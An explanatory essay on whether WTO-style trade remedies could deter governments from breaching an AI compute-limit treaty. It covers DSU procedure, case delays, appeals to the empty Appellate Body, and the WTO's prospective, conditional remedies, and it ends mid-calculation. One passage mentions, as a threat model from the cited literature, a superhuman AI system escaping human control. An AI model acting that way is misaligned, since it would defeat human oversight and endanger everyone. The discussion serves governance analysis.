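# Could WTO-style remedies deter a race to a decisive AI capability? Delay, forward-looking sanctions and the alternatives

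## How a WTO dispute works and why it is proposed as a model for AI rules

Most of the world's governments use the World Trade Organization (WTO) to agree on the rules of international trade and settle disputes over them. On January 1, 1995, it succeeded the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty that 128 countries eventually signed. Members promise, among other things, to keep tariffs under agreed ceilings, to treat goods from all other members alike and to avoid harmful subsidies. The Congressional Research Service's *Dispute Settlement in the World Trade Organization (WTO)* (2012) explains that governments accept these promises as a package when they join, along with a compulsory procedure for dealing with members that break them.

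An international agreement to restrain dangerous AI development would also need a procedure like this. Several writers on AI governance have suggested trade restrictions as the penalty for a breach, and one recent international report cites the WTO system as an example to learn from. Whether the example fits depends on how that system works.

### From complaint to retaliation

The WTO's rules for settling disputes are in its *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, usually called the Dispute Settlement Understanding (DSU). All WTO members administer it, meeting as the Dispute Settlement Body (DSB).

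A dispute opens with consultations. The government that receives a complaint has 10 days to reply and 30 days to start confidential talks. If 60 days pass without a settlement, the complaining government may ask for a panel. In urgent cases it may ask after 20 days, and the only example of urgency in the text is perishable goods.

A panel normally has three members. The WTO secretariat proposes candidates, and if the two governments cannot agree within 20 days, either may ask the Director-General to choose. The panel reads written submissions, holds two rounds of hearings, shows both sides an interim report and then issues a final one, as a rule within six months. If it finds a breach, it recommends that the losing government bring its measure into line with the agreements, but it sets no penalty at this stage.

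Either side may appeal on points of law. The Appellate Body has seven seats, and three of its members hear each case. They normally have 60 days to report, and at most 90. They can uphold, modify or reverse the panel's legal findings.

A loser that cannot comply immediately then gets a grace period, called the "reasonable period of time". It can propose a length for the DSB to approve, or agree on one with the winner. If neither happens, an arbitrator sets the period, with a guideline maximum of 15 months.

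When the grace period ends, the two governments may well disagree about whether anything has changed. *The Remedy Gap* (2011), by the legal scholar Rachel Brewster, gives the example of a case over American restrictions on internet gambling. The United States announced that it had complied, based on a Justice Department letter that repeated its legal position from the original proceedings. A compliance panel, made up of the original panelists where possible, settles such disagreements. It has 90 days, and its report can also be appealed.

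Under one article, the DSB must authorize retaliation within 30 days of the end of the grace period, well before a compliance panel could report. Trade lawyers call this drafting flaw the sequencing problem. According to Brewster, the members have never agreed on an amendment to fix it. The Congressional Research Service describes how governments get around it by agreeing privately, in each case, to let the compliance panel go first.

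If the loser is still in breach, the winner can negotiate for compensation, which is voluntary, or ask the DSB for permission to retaliate. Retaliation means withdrawing trade benefits that the winner owes the loser, usually by putting extra tariffs on some of the loser's products. The loser can object to the proposed amount, and Brewster finds that it almost always does. Arbitrators then set the amount, which must be equivalent to the trade harm the breach is causing, and neither side can appeal their figure. The winner should first retaliate in the sector where the breach occurred. If that would be impractical or ineffective, it can retaliate in other sectors and, in serious cases, under other agreements, for instance by suspending protection of the loser's patents and copyrights. Retaliation must stop once the loser removes the offending measure.

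The dispute over hormone-treated beef went through every stage of the process. The European Union had banned meat from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones. The Appellate Body found the ban inconsistent with the WTO's agreement on food safety measures, and the DSB adopted the ruling in February 1998. The European Union did not comply, and in 1999 the United States imposed 100 percent duties on some European goods. Some of those duties were still in place in May 2009, when the two sides agreed that Europe would let in more American beef. Most disputes end much earlier. Of the 450 complaints members had filed by November 2012, about a third had produced a panel report.

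### Reverse consensus and the bargain behind it

Under the old GATT system, the members decided by consensus whether to send a case to a panel and whether to adopt the panel's report. As a member, the accused government could block either step. Brewster notes that accused governments surprisingly often chose not to. Later GATT practice gave complainants something close to a right to a panel, but the losing government could still block adoption of the report.

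The DSU reversed the rule. When a government asks for a panel, a report comes up for adoption, or a winning government asks to retaliate, the DSB must approve unless there is a consensus to refuse, a rule known as reverse consensus. Consensus means that no member present formally objects, so the government that wants the decision can block a refusal by objecting to it. This makes approval close to automatic. In the WTO's first fifteen years, the DSB never failed to adopt an Appellate Body report.

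The DSB appoints Appellate Body members by ordinary consensus rather than reverse consensus, so a single government can block appointments. The United States did so until, in December 2019, too few members remained to hear a case. Under WTO rules, a panel report cannot be adopted until any appeal is over, so a losing government could then stall a ruling by appealing to a body that was unable to sit. An AI agreement that copied reverse consensus would have to protect the appointment of judges as carefully as the adoption of their rulings.

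Governments rarely submit to compulsory judgment, but those that created the WTO did so as part of a bargain. During the Uruguay Round, the negotiations of 1986 to 1994 that established the organization, the United States complained that GATT could not credibly threaten anyone with sanctions. It had begun imposing its own, under Section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974, whenever it judged that another country was trading unfairly. The European Communities and Japan were less keen on a court-like system, but they insisted that the American sanctions stop.

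Each side got what it most wanted. The United States got compulsory panels, deadlines and retaliation that a defendant could not veto. The others got Article 23 of the DSU, which bars a member from deciding for itself that another has broken the rules, setting the compliance deadline itself, or retaliating before the DSB authorizes it. Brewster sees this as a compromise that made sanctions easier to obtain but postponed them to the end of the case.

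That delay is the most important feature for AI, because a government that has agreed not to impose sanctions on its own has no lawful trade response while the case runs. The negotiators seem to have expected a short wait. Brewster named this interval the "remedy gap" and found that it can easily last three years or more, and that the harm done in the meantime generally goes without a remedy.

### What an AI agreement might forbid

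The most common proposal is to limit the computation used to train an AI system. Computing power is convenient to regulate because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which inspectors may be able to find and count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, contains a full draft treaty that would set such a limit. The treaty measures training in floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps that chips carry out. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 top-end AI chips outside monitored facilities (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025).

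The ban is strict. By the draft's estimates, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the permitted maximum, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) uses the same kind of cap but imagines governments raising it in steps as the risks come under control.

If a government broke an AI rule for ordinary commercial gain, the case would look much like a trade dispute. The case would be harder if the government broke the rule to get a decisive AI capability, meaning one that would give its holder a lasting advantage that others could not reverse, or one whose failure nobody could repair.

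The first half of that definition is a looser version of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. A decisive capability only requires a lead that other states can no longer undo. The second half covers the outcome that worries Scher and colleagues most, in which a system much more capable than people escapes human control and there is no second attempt. The government that broke the rule would then lose along with everyone else, although it may not have expected to when it chose to break it.

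Some researchers doubt that AI would give any state so much power. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that a lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, might not bring domination, partly because rivals could sabotage the leader and partly because the leader could lose control of its own systems. Deterrence, however, depends at least as much on how valuable a government believes the lead to be as on its actual value.

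Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the temptation to race as a table of payoffs for two rival states. As the racers see it, a state that races alone gets 4 points and the rival that held back gets 0. If both hold back they get 3 each, and if both race they get 2 each. Racing is the better choice whatever the other side does, although both states would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then correct for the dangers of a race and for doubts about the prize, lowering the payoff for racing alone to 3 and for a mutual race to 1. Racing alone now brings no more than joint restraint, but a state that expects its rival to race still does better by racing too (1 point against 0).

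In this table, enforcement lowers the payoff for racing. If the first set of numbers is taken literally, a guaranteed penalty of more than 2 points would make restraint the better choice in every case. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, so the exact figure doesn't matter. To deter racing, a sanction must make the government expect, before it acts, to lose more than it stands to gain.

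### Who invokes the trade model

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) makes the clearest appeal to the WTO. The conference is an international organization based in Beijing, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the program behind the report. The report draws lessons from the regimes for nuclear safety, climate science, trade and public health. Its paragraph on trade credits the WTO with binding arbitration and uniform enforcement of rules, and recommends it as a source of insight for "transparent, impartial, and enforceable dispute resolution mechanisms" for AI. The paragraph does not discuss how long a case takes or what a loser has to pay, so it endorses the WTO's general design more than its remedies.

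Other proposals use parts of the idea without the WTO label. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) called for a new international organization with binding powers to make rules, settle disputes and enforce the outcome. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a plan by Robert Trager and colleagues for a body that would certify states' compliance with AI standards. Certified states would restrict their trade in AI products with uncertified ones. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists trade restrictions among the possible penalties for exceeding a compute limit.

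Trade is only one of several models proposed for AI rules. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds writers drawing on civil aviation, climate science, particle physics, financial standard-setting and arms control, as well as nuclear governance, its main subject. A weakness in the nuclear model helps explain the WTO's appeal. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect and report but cannot punish. It refers violations to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, each hold a veto. At the WTO, neither could veto the other's request to retaliate.

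Few people have worked out what enforcement of an AI agreement would involve. Wasil and colleagues leave responses to violations for future research. Finke finds that existing proposals mostly assume sanctions or escalation to the Security Council, though in a few, states hold technical keys to one another's AI infrastructure. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that there are few concrete proposals and offer severe economic sanctions as a baseline known from other fields. They add that enforcement would have to be very strong and might have to respond to quite small violations.

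As of early December 2026, no AI agreement between governments with WTO-style trade remedies appears to be in force. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the World Internet Conference calls the first legally binding treaty on the subject, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Stan (2026) reports in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* that 29 countries signed a treaty in July to set up that new intergovernmental body. In September, six companies signed a one-page safety pact at the White House. President Trump called it "morally binding", but according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026), the pact specifies no consequences for a company that ignores it.

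The designers of an AI treaty could therefore still choose its remedies. They would need to judge whether the threat of WTO-style retaliation could deter a government that believes a decisive AI capability is within reach and, if not, whether a faster remedy or one that covers past harm would do better.

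## How long it takes to reach authorized retaliation

A winning government could wait 31 months for authorization to retaliate even if everyone kept to the DSU's time limits. That total includes 60 days of consultations, 12 months for a panel and an appeal, a 15-month grace period and 60 days to arbitrate the amount of retaliation. A compliance panel would add another three months.

In practice, almost every stage overruns its time limit. Brewster averaged the length of disputes begun in the WTO's first fifteen years. Raghu Ram (2018), in *Cracks in the 'Crown Jewel'*, measured how far each stage overran between 1995 and June 2018. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, compared the WTO's first cases with recent ones while the Appellate Body was losing its members. The table adds Raghu Ram's average overruns to the time limits to give total times. It excludes the few extreme cases that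 Raghu Ram sets aside, such as the dispute over aircraft subsidies.

| Stage | Limit in the DSU | Average in practice | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the panel members | 20 days to agree, then 10 for the Director-General | 54 days (1995–1999), 116 (2010–2014), 99 (2015–2018) | Raghu Ram |
| Panel, from establishment to published report | 9 months | 12 months (1995–1999), 20 (2010–2014), 23 (2015–2018) | Raghu Ram |
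| Appeal | 60 days, at most 90 | 83 days (1995–1999), 107 (2010–2014), 164 (2015–2018) | Raghu Ram |
| Panel and appeal, from establishment to adoption | 12 months | 16.7 months (1995–1999), 19.6 (2000–2004), 24.9 (2005–2009) | Brewster |
| Grace period | 15 months, as a guideline | 11.5 months where an arbitrator set it | Cato Institute |
| Compliance panel | 90 days | 157 days (1995–1999), 238 (2000–2004), 320 (2005–2009) | Raghu Ram |
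| Compliance panel and appeal, to adoption | 90 days, plus 60 to 90 for the appeal | 7.8 months (1995–1999), 12.1 (2000–2004), 16.2 (2005–2009) | Brewster |
| Arbitration over the amount | 60 days from the end of the grace period | No meaningful average | Raghu Ram |

The last row has no average because the sequencing problem makes its time limit meaningless. In a dispute over American rules on tuna, the limit expired in September 2013, but the DSB did not send the matter to arbitration until March 2016.

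Brewster's figures are now out of date, and they were probably too low when she published them. She could average only the cases that had finished by mid-2011, so the slowest of those begun in 2005–2009 are missing. The 16.7-month average is based on 42 appealed cases, but the 24.9-month average is based on only 13. The averages for appealed compliance rulings are based on samples of two, six and eleven.

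Still, they give a rough idea of the whole journey. Two months of consultations, 24.9 months to an adopted ruling, 11.5 months of grace and 16.2 months for an appealed compliance ruling come to about four and a half years, and the arbitrators have yet to start on the amount. (Adding averages from different sets of cases is crude, and most disputes never go this far.)

Panels kept missing their deadlines in the 2010s. Raghu Ram counted 39 panels that the DSB established between 2010 and 2014, of which two met their deadlines. None of the 23 established from 2015 onward did, though seven were still at work when the count ended. The Cato Institute found that the WTO's first ten panels took 226 to 455 days to publish a report, while the ten most recent took 365 to 1,117 days. In one of its examples, a Korean complaint about American duties on washing machines, more than four years passed between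 the request for consultations and the end of the grace period. Canada told the DSB in May 2015 that its case against American meat-labeling rules had taken five and a half years to reach the retaliation stage.

Nobody seems to have published comparable averages for the 2020s. There are fewer new cases to average, with 13 in 2025 and 10 in 2024 according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). An average would also be hard to interpret now that some appeals are never decided.

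Even with these delays, the WTO is not slow for an international tribunal. The Cato Institute thinks it may still be among the fastest in the world, and in 2018 Raghu Ram described the system as under pressure but not yet in full crisis. Brewster agrees that the durations are unremarkable for national and international courts, but she objects that the injured country gets nothing for the time it spends waiting.

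### Cotton, Airbus and olives

When Brewster wrote, Brazil's case against American cotton subsidies was the most recent to reach authorized retaliation. She had worked at the office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) during the case. The panel was formed on May 19, 2003. Arbitrators ruled on Brazil's request to retaliate on August 31, 2009, and the DSB authorized retaliation on November 19, six and a half years after the panel was formed.

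The Airbus case took more than twice as long. The United States requested consultations over European subsidies to the aircraft maker on October 6, 2004, and a panel in May 2005. The panel issued its report on June 30, 2010. The European Union (EU) appealed, and a second round followed over whether it had complied. Arbitrators finally set the amount on October 2, 2019. The DSB authorized tariffs on up to $7.5 billion of European goods on October 14 (Nebehay, *WTO clears U.S. to target EU goods with tariffs over Airbus*, 2019), 15 years and eight days after the first request. At that meeting, the EU's delegates spoke of a 15-year "saga" (European External Action Service, *EU Statement at the Special DSB Meeting*, 2019).

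The EU had brought a matching complaint about American support for Boeing, and that panel also took five years. Brewster thinks the length of the two cases may be unique, and Raghu Ram leaves them out of the main averages for the same reason. They deserve more weight for AI because they are the closest thing in trade law to a technology race, with two great powers each backing its own champion in a complicated industry and accusing the other of cheating.

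The dispute over Spanish olives is a useful test of how fast the system can work, because it was small by comparison and both governments behaved fairly well. The United States put duties on ripe olives from Spain on August 1, 2018, partly to offset European farm subsidies. According to the USTR, the EU requested consultations on January 29, 2019 and a panel on May 16, and the DSB established the panel on June 24. The panel still had no members 106 days later, when the EU asked the Director-General to choose them. He did so in ten days.

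The DSB adopted the panel's ruling against the United States on December 20, 2021, almost 30 months after establishing the panel, when the limit without an appeal was nine months. The compliance panel's report, WTO's *United States* (2024), describes what happened next. The United States and the EU agreed on a grace period ending on January 14, 2023. Two days after it ended, the United States announced that it had complied. The EU disagreed, but waited until April 28 to request new consultations and until July to request a compliance panel. As the two had agreed, the United States let that panel go ahead at the first DSB meeting. The three original panelists took the case again and published their report on February 20, 2024, 207 days after the DSB had referred it to them, compared with a limit of 90 days.

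The DSB adopted this second ruling on March 19, 2024 (Kanth 2024, *General Council must oversee DSS reform discussions, say Members*). Setting the amount of retaliation took another 19 months. The EU claimed $33.5 million a year, and the United States would concede no more than $6.15 million (USTR 2025, *U.S. Opening Statement at the Meeting of the Arbitrator with the Parties*). On October 29, 2025, the same three panelists, acting as arbitrators, set the amount at $13.64 million a year. The DSB authorized retaliation on December 19 (WTO 2025).

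By then almost seven years had passed since the complaint and more than seven since the duties. Neither side ever appealed, though the United States could have blocked the first ruling in 2021 by appealing to the Appellate Body, which had no members. The EU caused some of the delay by letting months pass in 2023 and by telling the compliance panel that it could not attend a planning meeting in person before late August. So a case can take this long even when no one tries very hard to obstruct it.

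### Complexity, staffing and deliberate delay

When a panel misses its deadline, it must tell the DSB why, and Raghu Ram counted the reasons given. Complexity was the most common at first. Panels cited it in 14 disputes in 1995–1999 and 22 in the next five years, but in only seven from 2015 to mid-2018. By then a staff shortage at the WTO secretariat had become the most common reason, with 11 mentions. The notices are often vague, and Raghu Ram warns readers to treat the counts with considerable caution.

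Complex cases take up scarce staff time, so simpler ones have to wait. In a case over Europe's handling of genetically modified crops, the panel's chairman reported that the secretariat's professional staff had spent seven or eight work years on the reports, and said that panels could not finish such cases on time without more staff. In August 2015, Korea complained to the WTO's Dispute Settlement Body that its challenge to American duties on steel products faced a 15-month delay before the panel could start. Its companies were losing $10 million a month, or $150 million over the delay.

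More money would help with staffing, and the Director-General did hire staff, but complexity is harder to fix. Cases that depend on science or technology take longer because panels have to consult experts, and an AI dispute would probably be one of these. Whether someone trained a model with more than 10²⁴ operations is a technical question, and much of the evidence would be inside the defendant's data centers.

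Defendants also control some of a case's complexity. Brewster points out that they can lengthen a case by raising more defenses and filing more documents. She quotes two trade lawyers, Gary Horlick and Judith Coleman, who had heard lawyers for WTO members say openly that they were taking every delay available. A government has a motive to delay because it keeps the benefits of its measure for as long as the case lasts.

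Governments also took time to discover some of the options the procedure gave them. Nobody requested a compliance panel until December 1998, when the EU, which had lost a case over its banana imports, asked for one itself. The DSB established four more within a year. Of the compliance rulings requested in 1995–1999, 40 percent were appealed, rising to 63 percent in the next five years and 80 percent in the five after that. The rise suggests that a tactic was spreading, but the evidence is thin. The percentages come from only five, eight and ten rulings, and when Brewster starts the count at the bananas request instead, the share is 70 percent in the first five years and 67 percent in the next five. The average time for the compliance stage rises on either count.

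It is hard to tell how much of the total delay is deliberate. Brewster does not claim that governments routinely drag out cases, and thinks many litigate in good faith. The panels' explanations for delays don't settle the question. The most common one in 2010–2014, given in 21 disputes, was that the panel had agreed its schedule with the parties, which include the complainant. Sometimes both sides want more time. China won a panel report on Turkish restrictions on electric vehicles in July 2026, and the two governments have since jointly asked the DSB more than once to postpone adopting it.

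Deterrence depends less on the average delay than on the longest one a determined defendant could arrange. A government that planned to break an AI agreement would know the procedure in advance and could prepare to use every step of it to delay retaliation.

### Appeals "into the void"

Before December 2019, a losing government could only delay the outcome. It can now stop a case by appealing to the empty Appellate Body, which trade lawyers call "appealing into the void." The panel report is then never adopted, so the grace period never begins, a compliance panel has nothing to examine, and the winning government cannot ask to retaliate. Reverse consensus cannot force adoption, because the report never comes up for a decision.

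The loser breaks no procedural rule by appealing to the empty Appellate Body, since the DSU gives every party a right to appeal. Appeals in 25 disputes were pending at the end of 2022, according to the WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023). The United States, which keeps the Appellate Body empty by blocking appointments, has used the tactic itself. In February 2026 it appealed a ruling in China's favor on tax credits under the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes clean energy. Kanth (2026), in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, notes that the United States blocked new appointments for the 95th time at the same meeting.

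In 2020, some WTO members set up a substitute for the Appellate Body, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Participants promise to take appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators from a standing pool of ten. Cambodia joined in September 2026, bringing the MPIA to 62 members and 60.4 percent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). Governments outside the MPIA can also agree to appeal arbitration for a single case. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* examines an award under the MPIA, on Colombian duties on frozen fries, and one under a single-case agreement, on Turkish rules for pharmaceuticals.

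All of this depends on the loser's consent, given either in advance or during the case. According to EEAS's *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (2026), the EU repeatedly invited Indonesia to join the MPIA or accept something similar, but Indonesia refused and appealed a ruling on its raw materials to the Appellate Body, which has no members. When a panel ruled against European duties on Indonesian steel in October 2025, both governments appealed, so the EU, the MPIA's main sponsor, now has an appeal before the same empty body. China belongs to the MPIA but the United States does not, so if the two leading AI powers had a dispute under these rules today, whichever lost before the panel could leave the case unresolved by appealing.

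The Appellate Body does not look close to being restored. Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* reported that the United States blocked the appointment of members for the hundredth time in late September 2026. By November 24 the count had reached 102, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The proposal to begin filling the seats now has the support of 132 WTO members. The United States replied that the Appellate Body had for years created rights and obligations that WTO members never agreed to, and cited 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. It also rejected the argument that the body should operate fully while WTO members discuss reform.

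Those discussions continue. At a session in October, members considered making panel reports final, which would end all appeals, including appeals into the void. But changing the DSU requires consensus, so any government that wants to keep the option of a blocking appeal could veto the change.

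## What a losing country owes, and what it does not

When a government loses a WTO case, its only duty is to stop breaking the rule. If it does so before its grace period ends, it owes nothing for the harm already done.

This outcome depends on two rules that people often confuse. The remedy is prospective, so only harm after the compliance deadline counts toward the amount of retaliation. It is also conditional, so retaliation must end once the losing country complies and cannot begin if the country has already complied.

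Suppose an illegal tariff costs an exporting country $50 million a year. The grace period ends after four years, and the DSB is ready to authorize retaliation a year later, by which time the exporter has lost $250 million. Because the remedy is prospective, the arbitrators ignore the $200 million lost before the deadline and allow retaliation worth $50 million a year. The remedy is also conditional, so if the importing country abolishes the tariff in the last week of the fifth year, retaliation never starts and the exporter gets no compensation for any of the five years.

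A treaty could include either rule without the other. Under a prospective but unconditional remedy, the importing country would be liable for the fifth year even after abolishing the tariff. Under a retrospective but conditional remedy, the exporter could retaliate for the whole $250 million, but only while the tariff remained in force.

### Where the two rules appear in the treaty

The two rules come from five provisions of the WTO treaty on disputes.

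Article 3.7 ranks the possible outcomes. A settlement that both sides accept is best. Failing that, the "first objective" is usually to get the measure withdrawn. Compensation is a stopgap when immediate withdrawal is impracticable, and retaliation is the "last resort". The ranking does not include reparation for past losses.

Under Article 19.1 of the DSU, a panel that finds a breach can only recommend compliance and suggest how to achieve it. Vidigal (2022) points out in *Remedies and Compliance* that the DSU does not provide for reparation at this stage.

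Mexico tested that limit in two cases about Guatemala's antidumping duties (extra tariffs on imports that a government believes are priced unfairly low) on cement. Both panels concluded that Guatemala should never have opened the investigation that led to the duties, and Mexico asked for its exporters' money back. Matsushita, Schoenbaum and colleagues (2015), in *Enforcement of WTO Obligations*, report that both panels thought Guatemala should revoke the duties, but neither would call for a refund. The second panel said the request raised "important systemic issues" about what a recommendation can require.

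Under Article 22.1, compensation and retaliation are temporary, and available only if the losing country has not complied by the end of the grace period. Compensation gives the winner some relief while the breach continues, usually through better trade access, but despite its name it does not pay for earlier losses.

Article 22.4 caps retaliation at the "level of the nullification or impairment", the treaty's term for the trade benefits the complaining country has lost, but sets no date from which to count those losses.

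Article 22.8 is the clearest source of the conditional rule. The losing country can end retaliation by removing the measure, providing some other solution to the injury, or settling with the winner.

The prospective rule has a weaker basis in the text. Brewster argues that nothing in it excludes past harm. Arbitrators could count every year of injury under Article 22.4 and still require the winner to stop retaliating as soon as the loser complied. She thinks this is arguably the more natural reading. The word "level" gives some support to the usual one, since retaliation runs at so many dollars a year while past losses are a lump sum. But the prospective rule rests mainly on the practice of arbitrators, who have kept to it consistently. (One panel did order a company to repay a past subsidy, in a case about Australian automotive leather, but most WTO members disliked the ruling.)

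If Brewster is right, future arbitrators could start counting past harm without a change to the treaty. But Article 22.8 would prevent them from dropping the conditional rule without one.

### Bananas and cotton

The banana dispute shows how arbitrators apply the prospective rule. After losing the original case, the European Union revised its import rules, and the new version took effect on January 1, 1999. A compliance panel found that the new version also broke WTO rules, and Ecuador asked for permission to impose $450 million in retaliation.

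In their March 2000 decision, printed in the WTO's *Dispute Settlement Reports 2000* (2002), the arbitrators counted Ecuador's losses under the revised rules but not those under the original rules. They noted that both governments took the revised rules as the basis for the calculation, so the arbitrators did not have to justify leaving out the earlier years. According to the European Commission, Ecuador eventually received authorization for $201.6 million. Since Ecuador had not claimed for the earlier years, the reduction from its claim must have come from other parts of the calculation.

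Brazil's cotton case is a better test of the conditional rule, because Brazil did contest it. One of the American subsidies it had challenged, Step 2, rewarded the use of American cotton over imported cotton. The United States had until July 1, 2005 to end the program, but Congress did not repeal it until the following summer, and payments continued until then. Brazil asked for a one-time authorization to retaliate by $350 million for those 13 months.

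A commentary by the law firm White & Case (2009) explains how the timing hurt Brazil's claim. Step 2 was still running when Brazil filed its request to retaliate. By the time the DSB set up a compliance panel, Congress had repealed the program, and the panel declined to rule on it. Brazil argued that Article 22.8 limits how long retaliation may last but does not prevent the DSB from authorizing it. In a statement to the WTO arbitrators in March 2009, the United States objected that, under that reading, a winning country could wait ten years after a program had ended and still demand its one-time retaliation.

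The arbitrators rejected Brazil's request. They saw no "legitimate basis" for retaliating over past payments when no panel had found those payments in breach of the ruling and the breach had ended. The repeal therefore helped the United States both by ending the breach and by giving the compliance panel a reason not to examine it. For the subsidies still in place, Brazil could retaliate by $294.7 million a year at first, about a ninth of what it had sought.

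All the Step 2 payments in Brazil's claim came after the compliance deadline, so the prospective rule would not have excluded them. The conditional rule alone defeated the claim. The special rules for prohibited subsidies did not help Brazil, even though they allow "appropriate countermeasures" and tie the amount less strictly to the complainant's injury than Article 22.4 does.

### Origins in the GATT

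Both rules developed long before the WTO existed. The GATT of 1947 had a single article on settling disputes, which allowed the member governments, acting together, to authorize retaliation if they considered the circumstances "serious enough". It did not require them to wait until the loser had ignored a ruling. Clair Wilcox, who chaired the negotiations, wrote in 1949 that the negotiators saw retaliation as a way of restoring the balance of a bargain. If one country took back a trade concession, the other could take back one of equal value. Wilcox also predicted that retaliation would work as a penalty in practice.

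Vidigal (2025), in *Not So Member-driven After All*, traces the waiting period to 1951. At the request of the Netherlands and Denmark, a GATT working party, the forerunner of a panel, examined American limits on dairy imports. It agreed that the circumstances were serious enough for retaliation, but advised the two governments to give the United States a reasonable period to put things right. A year later, the United States had not done so, and the Netherlands asked to limit its imports of American wheat flour to 57,000 tons in 1953. The members approved a limit of 60,000. The Dutch never put it into effect, and GATT members never authorized retaliation again.

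In 1955, another working party rejected a proposal for permanent rebalancing, under which an injured country would withdraw concessions and the breach could continue, on the grounds that this would treat compensating for a breach as no worse than ending it. A 1962 panel, ruling on complaints by Uruguay against a group of countries, set out a two-stage procedure. The losing governments would first have a reasonable period to remove their restrictions, and Uruguay could ask to retaliate only if they failed to do so, though it never asked. A follow-up report in 1964 specified that the recommendations would lapse as soon as the restrictions ended, which is an early version of the conditional rule.

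A 1965 note by the GATT Secretariat, the organization's permanent staff, described the two stages as "the normal course" of a dispute. Member governments wrote them into a formal understanding in 1979, and part of that text became Article 3.7 of the DSU.

Vidigal argues that the Secretariat largely developed this system itself from a handful of early reports, even though the WTO describes itself as "member-driven". The evidence for the Secretariat's role is thinner than the evidence for the panels' role. Most of the steps in this history are decisions by working parties and panels, and Vidigal's own conclusion describes a long dialogue among adjudicators, disputing governments and staff. The governments also approved the result twice, in 1979 and when they created the WTO. There is little sign that anyone chose these rules to deter governments from breaking their promises in the first place.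 The people who developed them were mostly trying to get existing trade barriers removed.

Matsushita and colleagues find that governments comply with most WTO rulings and that winning countries have seldom needed to retaliate.

There is also a good reason to want retaliation to end when the breach does, since it can otherwise last for decades. In 1962, the European Economic Community replaced West Germany's low duties on chicken with higher ones. A special panel valued the exports that American farmers had lost, and the United States raised tariffs to match, including a 25 percent tariff on light trucks. The panel was working under a different GATT article, on customs unions, and its decision led to a permanent rebalancing, with the United States still collecting the truck tariff sixty years later.

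Almost every trade agreement now has a similar system of remedies, including the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement and the African Continental Free Trade Area agreement. The designers of an AI agreement would therefore find much the same two rules in whichever one they used as a model.

### The general duty to repair harm

Outside trade law, a state that breaks an international obligation usually owes much more. In the *Chorzów Factory* case, the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, held that reparation must as far as possible "wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act". The UN's International Law Commission later set out the details in its articles on state responsibility.

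Under these rules, the state must stop the breach and repair the injury. Vidigal describes three forms of repair. Restitution means giving back what the state took, such as property, or releasing people it wrongly imprisoned. Compensation covers losses that restitution cannot undo. Satisfaction addresses moral injury, and a court often provides it simply by putting the breach on the public record.

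States can agree on different consequences in a treaty, and the treaty's rules then displace the general ones wherever the two conflict, a principle lawyers call *lex specialis*. Two articles of the DSU displace the duty of reparation. Article 19.1 gives panels a short list of remedies that does not include reparation. Article 23 requires governments seeking redress for a breach of WTO rules to use the DSU's procedures, so an injured country cannot take a claim for its past losses elsewhere. Matsushita and colleagues conclude that the remedies in Article 19.1 are the only ones available and that a losing government owes no compensation for the economic damage it has done.

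An AI treaty with no provisions on remedies could therefore be stricter, on paper, than one that copied the DSU. The International Court of Justice held in *LaGrand* that once it has jurisdiction over a dispute, it needs no separate authority to consider remedies. If an AI treaty gave the court jurisdiction and left the general law in place, an injured state could at least ask for full reparation.

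### Breaches that end before the ruling

The WTO's rules work best for something like a tariff, which does most of its harm while it is in force, and worst for an act that is soon over but has lasting effects. Brewster's examples are a subsidy already paid and a public contract already awarded. A company might use a one-time subsidy to build a factory and then take sales from foreign rivals for decades. But Brewster finds that arbitrators do not allow retaliation once the breach is over, even if its effects continue.

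A panel can still declare an expired measure illegal if that would help resolve the dispute. But Matsushita and colleagues argue that recommending a remedy for a measure that no longer exists would be "nonsensical". Without a recommendation, the government has nothing to comply with, so no deadline can pass and the right to retaliate never arises.

A forbidden AI training run could easily be a breach of this kind. Once the run ends, the government has the model. If the treaty banned only the training, a panel that met a year later might find no measure left to correct. The drafters could close this gap by also banning possession of the model, which would keep the government in breach until it had deleted every copy. Under the WTO's rules, however, the government would only have to delete the model by the deadline. It could keep any research results or weapon designs the model had already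 produced.

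## Why a government can break a rule, comply late and pay nothing

A government commits a hit-and-run breach when it adopts an illegal measure, defends it at every stage of the case and withdraws it just before retaliation could begin. A government can plan this in advance if it expects the case to last four years and knows that it will owe nothing if it complies at the end.

Suppose the measure is worth $100 million a year to the government, whether in revenue or in support from the industry it protects. Later benefits count for less than immediate ones. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, four years of benefits are worth about $363 million on the day the government makes its decision:

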